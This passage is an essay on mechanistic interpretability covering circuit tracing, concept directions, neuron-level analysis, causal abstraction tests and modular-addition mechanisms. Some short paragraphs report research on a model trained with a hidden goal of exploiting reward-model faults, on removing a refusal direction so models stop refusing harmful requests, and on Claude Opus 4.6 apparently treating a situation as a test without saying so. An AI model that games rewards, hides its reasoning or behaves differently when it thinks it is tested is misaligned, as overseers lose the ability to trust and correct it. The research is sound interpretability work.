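The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. The researcher chooses M and also λ, which balances the two terms. People or other AI models then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

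### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them, which contain the neurons, process the information at each position.

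The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, replaces the model's neurons with features, up to 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and these effects add up. Researchers can then draw the features as a graph and remove those that contribute little. With the standard settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

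One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The trace has three main steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that make the name of some capital more likely.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that favour "Austin".

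A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes, so the model uses a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the trace by changing the original model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

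The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the replacement features into a smaller model with 18 layers, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. The method also does not explain why attention moves information from one position to another. Because each trace covers a single prompt, it is closer to explaining why a particular can burst than to deriving the gas law.

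### Concepts as directions

Researchers in the top-down programme start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for a direction in the network's overall activity that corresponds to it. Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name "representation engineering". In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on many inputs that involve the concept and many that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

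*God Help Us* also gives an example of this. Suppose three neurons are at [0, 0, 0] by default and average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the input is about cats. The line from the first point to the second is the cat direction. If a new input then gives [0.4, 0.9, 0.2], a researcher can calculate that its activity reaches about half as far along that direction as the average for cat inputs, without a theory of what each neuron does.

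Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that adding or removing the right direction can strengthen, suppress or replace a concept. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Removing this direction from a model's activity mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

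Lindsey and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting supposed faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed fault was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for these faults cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent. When asked about law schools, the model ended 42 per cent of 50 sampled answers by telling the user to call the emergency number 911, and 56 per cent by urging the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero.

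Lindsey and colleagues found these features from the bottom up, with a transcoder. But each feature adds fixed directions to the network's activity, so suppressing a feature also changes that activity along those directions. Researchers in the two programmes therefore often make the same kind of change to a model and differ mainly in how they choose it.

A more recent method translates a model's overall activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions, which do not refer to neurons or circuits, indicated that the model was treating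 a situation as a test, although it did not say so in its output.

### The argument from the weather

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the bottom-up programme in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Scientists usually study complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts and many weak connections between them, by starting with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not trace the molecules of the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think neural networks are complex systems too. They add that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organization of the components matters more than any single one.

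Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often where the dangers lie. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes perhaps a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that does the same.

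The weather example supports explaining AI systems from their overall activity less than it seems to. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and of gases to calculate how each box affects its neighbours. The boxes are far larger than molecules, but the program still works from parts to the whole. The example is therefore a good argument for choosing parts of the right size, and the features and circuits used to explain AI systems are already much larger than single weights.

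*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers in the field can reject the charge of reductionism. In biology, a mechanism can be an organ, a cell or a channel in a cell's membrane, and each may contain smaller mechanisms. A biologist who explains the heart by its chambers and valves gives a mechanistic explanation without claiming that smaller parts are more important or more real.

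The argument about length is a good objection to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one to explaining single behaviours. The trace from Dallas to Austin is short, yet it predicted what happened when the researchers swapped Texas for California. The argument also applies to the top-down programme. In a model with 5,000 activations at each position, a direction is a list of 5,000 numbers, or about ten kilobytes, and it too leaves out almost all of the unusual cases.

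The history of heat supports the top-down programme better than the weather does. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, compares mechanistic interpretability with the research that turned working steam engines into the science of thermodynamics. But Carnot and Thomson developed that science from the large-scale behaviour of engines, without relying on molecules. They also had a good way to check their measure of temperature. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because their readings did not match one another, and thermal equilibrium gave a test of equal temperature that did not depend on anyone's idea of heat. The top-down programme has no comparably good check, and a direction for honesty depends on which examples of honesty the researcher chose.

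### Single neurons again

Hendrycks and Hiscott also based their case on the record of bottom-up research, including Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving this work lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple top-down baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The baseline was a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples. According to *God Help Us*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to religion.

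Since then, several groups have returned to studying the neurons themselves. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped make polysemantic neurons well known, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a pointed shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

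Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones. This is good evidence against superposition in that model, because superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated features together.

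Cammarata's evidence about language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts such growth as related offshoots rather than as a mixture.

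As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, the 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, although many reports compared the two. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* makes a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. That is still a large increase, though the standard for success has changed as well as the tools.

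In November his colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model made of many small "experts", only a few of which process each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage as opposed to a random one. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

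Researchers outside Goodfire reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control one task. The researchers also found the route from city to state to capital again, this time in neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have more than one use, such as one in a Llama model that adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.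 Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

The sceptics mostly accept these measurements but dispute what follows from them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture" and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks.

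Explaining a model from its neurons is also hard because it uses so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By contrast, three numbers are enough to predict the pressure of a gas. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear label, nobody could read all the labels for every token, so researchers would still need some way to summarize them.

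### Whether one way of dividing a network is correct

Cammarata thinks a network's neurons are the right units. Hendrycks prefers directions in overall activity, and people who train sparse autoencoders hope to find the features behind both. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, as people in such disputes often assume.

Williams and colleagues use feature splitting as their main example. If a researcher gives a sparse autoencoder more directions, one feature may divide into several narrower ones. A feature for cars might become separate features for sports cars, taxis and vans. They think this may simply show that the same network can be described in finer or coarser detail. People who believe in a single true set of features have to treat it as a fault in the method, because the number of features should not depend on a setting the researcher chose.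 Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several overlapping models for different purposes, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

The word "feature" sometimes refers to what a network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to the part of the network that represents it, such as a neuron or a direction. Researchers who agree that a model represents the bridge can still disagree about whether it does so with one neuron or many.

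Recent results fit this pluralism fairly well, since the best unit depended on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even under pluralism, some decompositions are better than others, just as some groupings of a gas's microstates are useless for predicting its pressure. Robertson's test for coarse-graining suggests a stricter standard than usefulness to a researcher. The later values of a good set of features would depend almost entirely on their earlier values, and very little on whatever the description leaves out. The correction terms in the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku show that its features do not yet meet this standard.

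### Borrowing renormalization

In 2026 a group of researchers proposed to organize these finer and coarser descriptions with renormalization, the method physicists use to calculate which details stop mattering at larger scales. They called the plan "scale-aware interpretability". They observed that natural data has structure at many scales, as letters form words and words form arguments, and that networks organize information in a corresponding way. A good method should therefore track how small features combine into larger ones. It should also put a limit on how much the discarded details can affect the result.

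Suppose a model has 50 features for breeds of dog, and each adds about the same amount to the probability of the word "animal". A researcher could replace all 50 with one dog feature equal to their sum. If the breeds' contributions never differ by more than 2 per cent, the error in the total contribution is at most about 2 per cent. But the combined feature would be useless for predicting which breed the model would name as the best sheepdog. Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on the output being predicted, as Woodward says of lower-level causes in general.

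A limit of this kind would improve on current practice, in which researchers usually remove the parts that seem unimportant and measure how much the average result changes. But the plan is not yet a working method, and it lacks some of what makes renormalization work in physics. In a magnet, each block consists of neighbouring spins, and the same rule applies to every block. The features in a network have no such obvious neighbours, so researchers have to decide which to merge, and a different choice could make different details seem irrelevant.

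### Where the likeness to a gas fails

The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable, so if two helium atoms trade places, nothing measurable changes. In a trained network, by contrast, shuffling the weights makes the model produce nonsense, even though their average and spread stay exactly the same. An engineer can renumber the neurons in a layer without affecting the output, as long as each neuron keeps its own connections, because this changes only the labels.

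Physicists can explain temperature by counting microstates because almost all microstates with the same energy behave alike. Training, by contrast, finds one of the very rare settings of the weights that produce good answers, so knowing how a typical setting behaves does not help us understand the trained model. Some averages do behave regularly. For example, average loss falls quite smoothly as engineers make models larger, but it does not show which concepts a model uses or what the model will do with a particular request.

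Exceptions also matter more in a network than in a gas. At 300 K, the arrangements of air molecules that would burst the can are too rare to matter, and no single molecule noticeably changes the force on the seam. But replacing one small group of features in the network changed its answer to the Dallas prompt.

For this reason, an average can hide rare, large errors. When Tigges and colleagues removed most of the weak activations, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent on average. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or it could mean no change on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and an increase of 29 times the normal average loss on the remaining one. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests happens 100 times a day.

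People who want to misuse a network can also trigger its rare failures deliberately, by searching for inputs on which it misbehaves. Outside thought experiments such as Maxwell's demon, nobody can search through the microstates of a gas and choose one that breaks the second law.

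## How to test a claimed link between a concept and a mechanism

Suppose a researcher says that a certain pattern of activity is a network's concept of a sum. This claim resembles one of Nagel's bridge laws because it connects a term in one description, "the sum of the first two numbers", to terms in another, the activations of particular neurons. Like the bridge law for gases, it needs a test that it could fail.

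A better test than finding a correlation is to change the network's activity and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Researchers did this for a single prompt when they replaced Texas features with California features and got the answer "Sacramento". Correlation is not enough because information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. A researcher can train a probe to read the sum from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

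### Intervening and translating

The theory of causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition. It compares a low-level model L, such as a network with all its neurons, with a high-level model H, such as a short algorithm. An intervention sets some of a model's variables to chosen values. In the version given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

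τ(result of i in L) = result of ω(i) in H.

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Each high-level variable usually has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. The translation ignores any neurons outside the groups and treats many different activations of a group as a single value. Geiger and colleagues compare this merging to Yablo's pigeon, for which scarlet and crimson both count as red.

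A gas meets the condition approximately. Suppose the sealed can of air is at 300 K and five atmospheres, and someone multiplies the speed of every molecule by √2, doubling each molecule's kinetic energy. We could follow the molecules to the wall and calculate the pressure they exert. Or we could translate the change into "set the temperature to 600 K" and use the gas law, which gives ten atmospheres. The two results almost always agree, apart from tiny chance fluctuations in the force on the wall.

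Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version to allow for such differences. It requires a measure of the distance between two results, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the distances into one number, such as their average. Sander Beckers and colleagues had proposed using the largest distance. The gas passes easily if we use the average, but it fails if we use the largest distance, unless we exclude the rare arrangements that break the gas law, such as all the molecules moving parallel to the length of the can. An average hides such exceptions, which is a bigger problem for a network than for a gas.

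### Swapping a sum

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method in 2021 with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores it at a certain location, and then adds c. The test is called an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at the location that is supposed to hold S. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for 9.
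3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity at that location with the recorded activity.
4. Check the output. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but the output would also be 12 if the location held b + c or a + c. A different second input distinguishes these possibilities. The table shows what the output for (1, 2, 3) would be after a swap with (4, 5, 6) or with (2, 4, 7).

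| What the location holds | Output after a swap with (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap with (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, which explains the method for a wider audience, calls one successful swap only "a piece of evidence". The match has to hold for every pair of inputs. If a, b and c are each whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A similar test has to show where the network stores c.

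For large networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what happens inside the network.

The activity that represents a sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

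Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on GPT-2 small, an early language model they had trained further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They could find each number separately up to the fourth of the model's 12 layers, but only the full sum by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the other partial sums, probably because the model can use the first number when it processes the second but cannot yet use the third. Even that sum matched only some of the swaps, and the stages had no clear boundaries.

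The hypothesis that a location holds the full sum a + b + c scored perfectly at every layer, even where the model had not yet added anything. Any location that contains all the information about the input will pass this test, so a perfect score can be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues got a closer match by using different algorithms for different inputs, and no algorithm for some. The explanation became more accurate for the remaining inputs as they left more inputs unexplained.

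### When the map does the work

Philosophers met a related problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early answers required only a map from the system's states to the computation's states that preserved the steps between them. After a series of "triviality" arguments, many philosophers concluded that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a stricter standard because the effects of interventions must match too, but they say it is still unclear which maps to allow.

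Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that matching interventions is not strict enough if any map is allowed. A rotation is a linear map, which can only combine activations by weighted sums. If the map may instead be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
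2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the theorem holds. The activations at each layer still identify the input, so the map can recover the input and compute whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, the map has to turn the new values back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations will make the rest of the network produce the same output as the algorithm, and the map can use those. The algorithm is then in the map rather than in the network. Oppenheim and Putnam's rule against trivial reductions excluded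 a similar trick.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They first used a small network that takes two pairs of items and outputs true if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the match with the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first. With more flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. A flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

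In another test, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should complete it with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses one. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learn the task, but flexible maps could still match them to the algorithm. With random weights, models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

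The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it does not cover the results for untrained models. Those results are more damaging in practice, because a model with random weights contains no procedure for deciding who received a mango. A perfect score must therefore come from the map.

Some results from the method still have value, though. In the 410-million-weight model, the score with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the rotation picks up something the model has learned. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may also add something that is not in the model.

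### Forty-five thousand explanations

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

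Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed into it. They found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can be described as computing either OR or AND, depending on which activations we count as "true", and nothing in the neuron determines that choice. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true, and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.2 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 0.6.

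They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to find where the network might carry it out. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one of them to the network perfectly, and both had perfect matches.

A network with redundant parts can contain several circuits that could each do the job alone, so the 85 circuits are less troubling than they look. This test does not show which of them produce the output in the full network. The different interpretations of one circuit are a more serious problem because, under them, the same neurons compute different things. Physicists could use thermal equilibrium to choose between Boltzmann's and Gibbs's temperatures, but no one has an equally good test for a logical operation in a network.

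Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. They could not completely search a large network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem might disappear in larger models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes this to show why.

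### Stricter tests

The most common remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations. This is reasonable if networks represent concepts as directions, as much of the evidence suggests they often do. But some concepts seem to have a more complicated form that a rotation would miss. Geiger and colleagues prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test, rather than build this restriction into the theory. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because simple maps may miss real structure, flexible ones can find structure that is not there, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

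Researchers can at least report how the score depends on the complexity of the map. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. How complex a map must be to score well may therefore be more informative than the best score. Running the same map on an untrained copy of the model would also show how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

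Another remedy is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. The flexible maps for the Juana and Kristi task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, apparently because they had memorized facts about particular names. An ordinary set of new test sentences would have missed this, so the test has to change something the map could have memorized. The map from molecules to the temperature of a simple gas would pass such a test, because the same short formula works for samples that nobody has measured.

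Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation must account for all of a network's states, and that researchers must show that any parts they leave out make no difference. This should help rule out circuits that could perform the computation but do not. Choosing the smallest circuit helps less, since neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also found that networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because these networks have less spare capacity.

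Another option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, even if it isn't unique. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues took this position after Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce misleading explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the opposing view that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal steps. It distinguishes explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match what happens at each layer.

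If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, nearly all of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network are false, but the tests cannot show which ones. Wu's position is enough for someone who wants to change a behaviour they can already measure. It is less useful for predicting what a network will do in new situations, because explanations that agree on every tested swap may disagree in those situations.

### The clock and the pizza

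Different neural networks sometimes do the same task by different mechanisms, much as gases and magnets have temperatures for different microscopic reasons. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers usually train small networks on the equivalent of a clock with more hours, such as 59.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network built like a language model did clock arithmetic by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This method became known as the "clock" algorithm.

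In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks use a different method. These networks also place the two numbers on a circle, but then take the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock, opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore find the answer from which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

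The two methods need different operations. The clock has to multiply values that come from the two inputs, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which standard neurons can compute more easily. Small changes to how a network is built or trained can determine which method it learns, and some networks use both at once.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

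In the networks, each neuron follows a wave that repeats a certain number of times around the circle, and it is active only for a group of similar answers. Several waves together narrow the possibilities down to one. McCracken and colleagues describe the score a network gives to a possible answer k, when adding a and b on a circle of n numbers, as

h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πf_m(k − a − b)/n),

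where each f is the number of times a wave repeats and m is the number of different waves. At the right answer, every term equals 1, so the score is m. With 59 numbers and a single wave that goes round once, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.994, so the network needs more waves to separate them clearly. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed grows only as the logarithm of n. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, for circles of many sizes. After they adjusted for how often each wave repeats, individual neurons from the different kinds of network also looked alike.

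The proof by McCracken and colleagues assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, which their experiments support. In an earlier attempt to unify the field, researchers proposed that a generalized clock also explains how networks combine permutations (ways of reordering a list), but Dashiell Stander and colleagues then found a different mechanism in those networks. McCracken and colleagues think that mechanism fits their account too, but they present the extension to other tasks as a hypothesis.

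### Which level explains a network

The shared procedure and the particular mechanism explain different things. The shared procedure explains why networks with different designs all manage with only a few waves, and it makes no difference to this explanation whether a given network is a clock or a pizza. But suppose a pizza network with a single circle is less reliable at 10 + 4 than at 9 + 5. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which is in no slice. A clock network doesn't have this problem, so to explain the error we need to know which mechanism the network uses. Woodward's condition leads to the same conclusion, because the choice of mechanism is irrelevant to the first effect and relevant to the second.

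Under causal abstraction, both explanations can be correct. If the clock algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network's weights, and a more general procedure is an exact abstraction of the clock algorithm, then the general procedure is also an abstraction of the weights. Oppenheim and Putnam's case for the unity of science relied on a similar chain. In practice, each link is approximate, and the errors can add up.

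Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an example of the "pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers know every part of a network exactly and still do not understand the whole. This is a good argument against expecting to understand a network from a list of its weights. It doesn't show that networks have laws independent of the weights, since anyone can calculate the result of every swap from the weights alone. Weinberg, who defended the lower level, thought that a calculation can succeed without explaining its result, and a trained network would be an extreme example of this.
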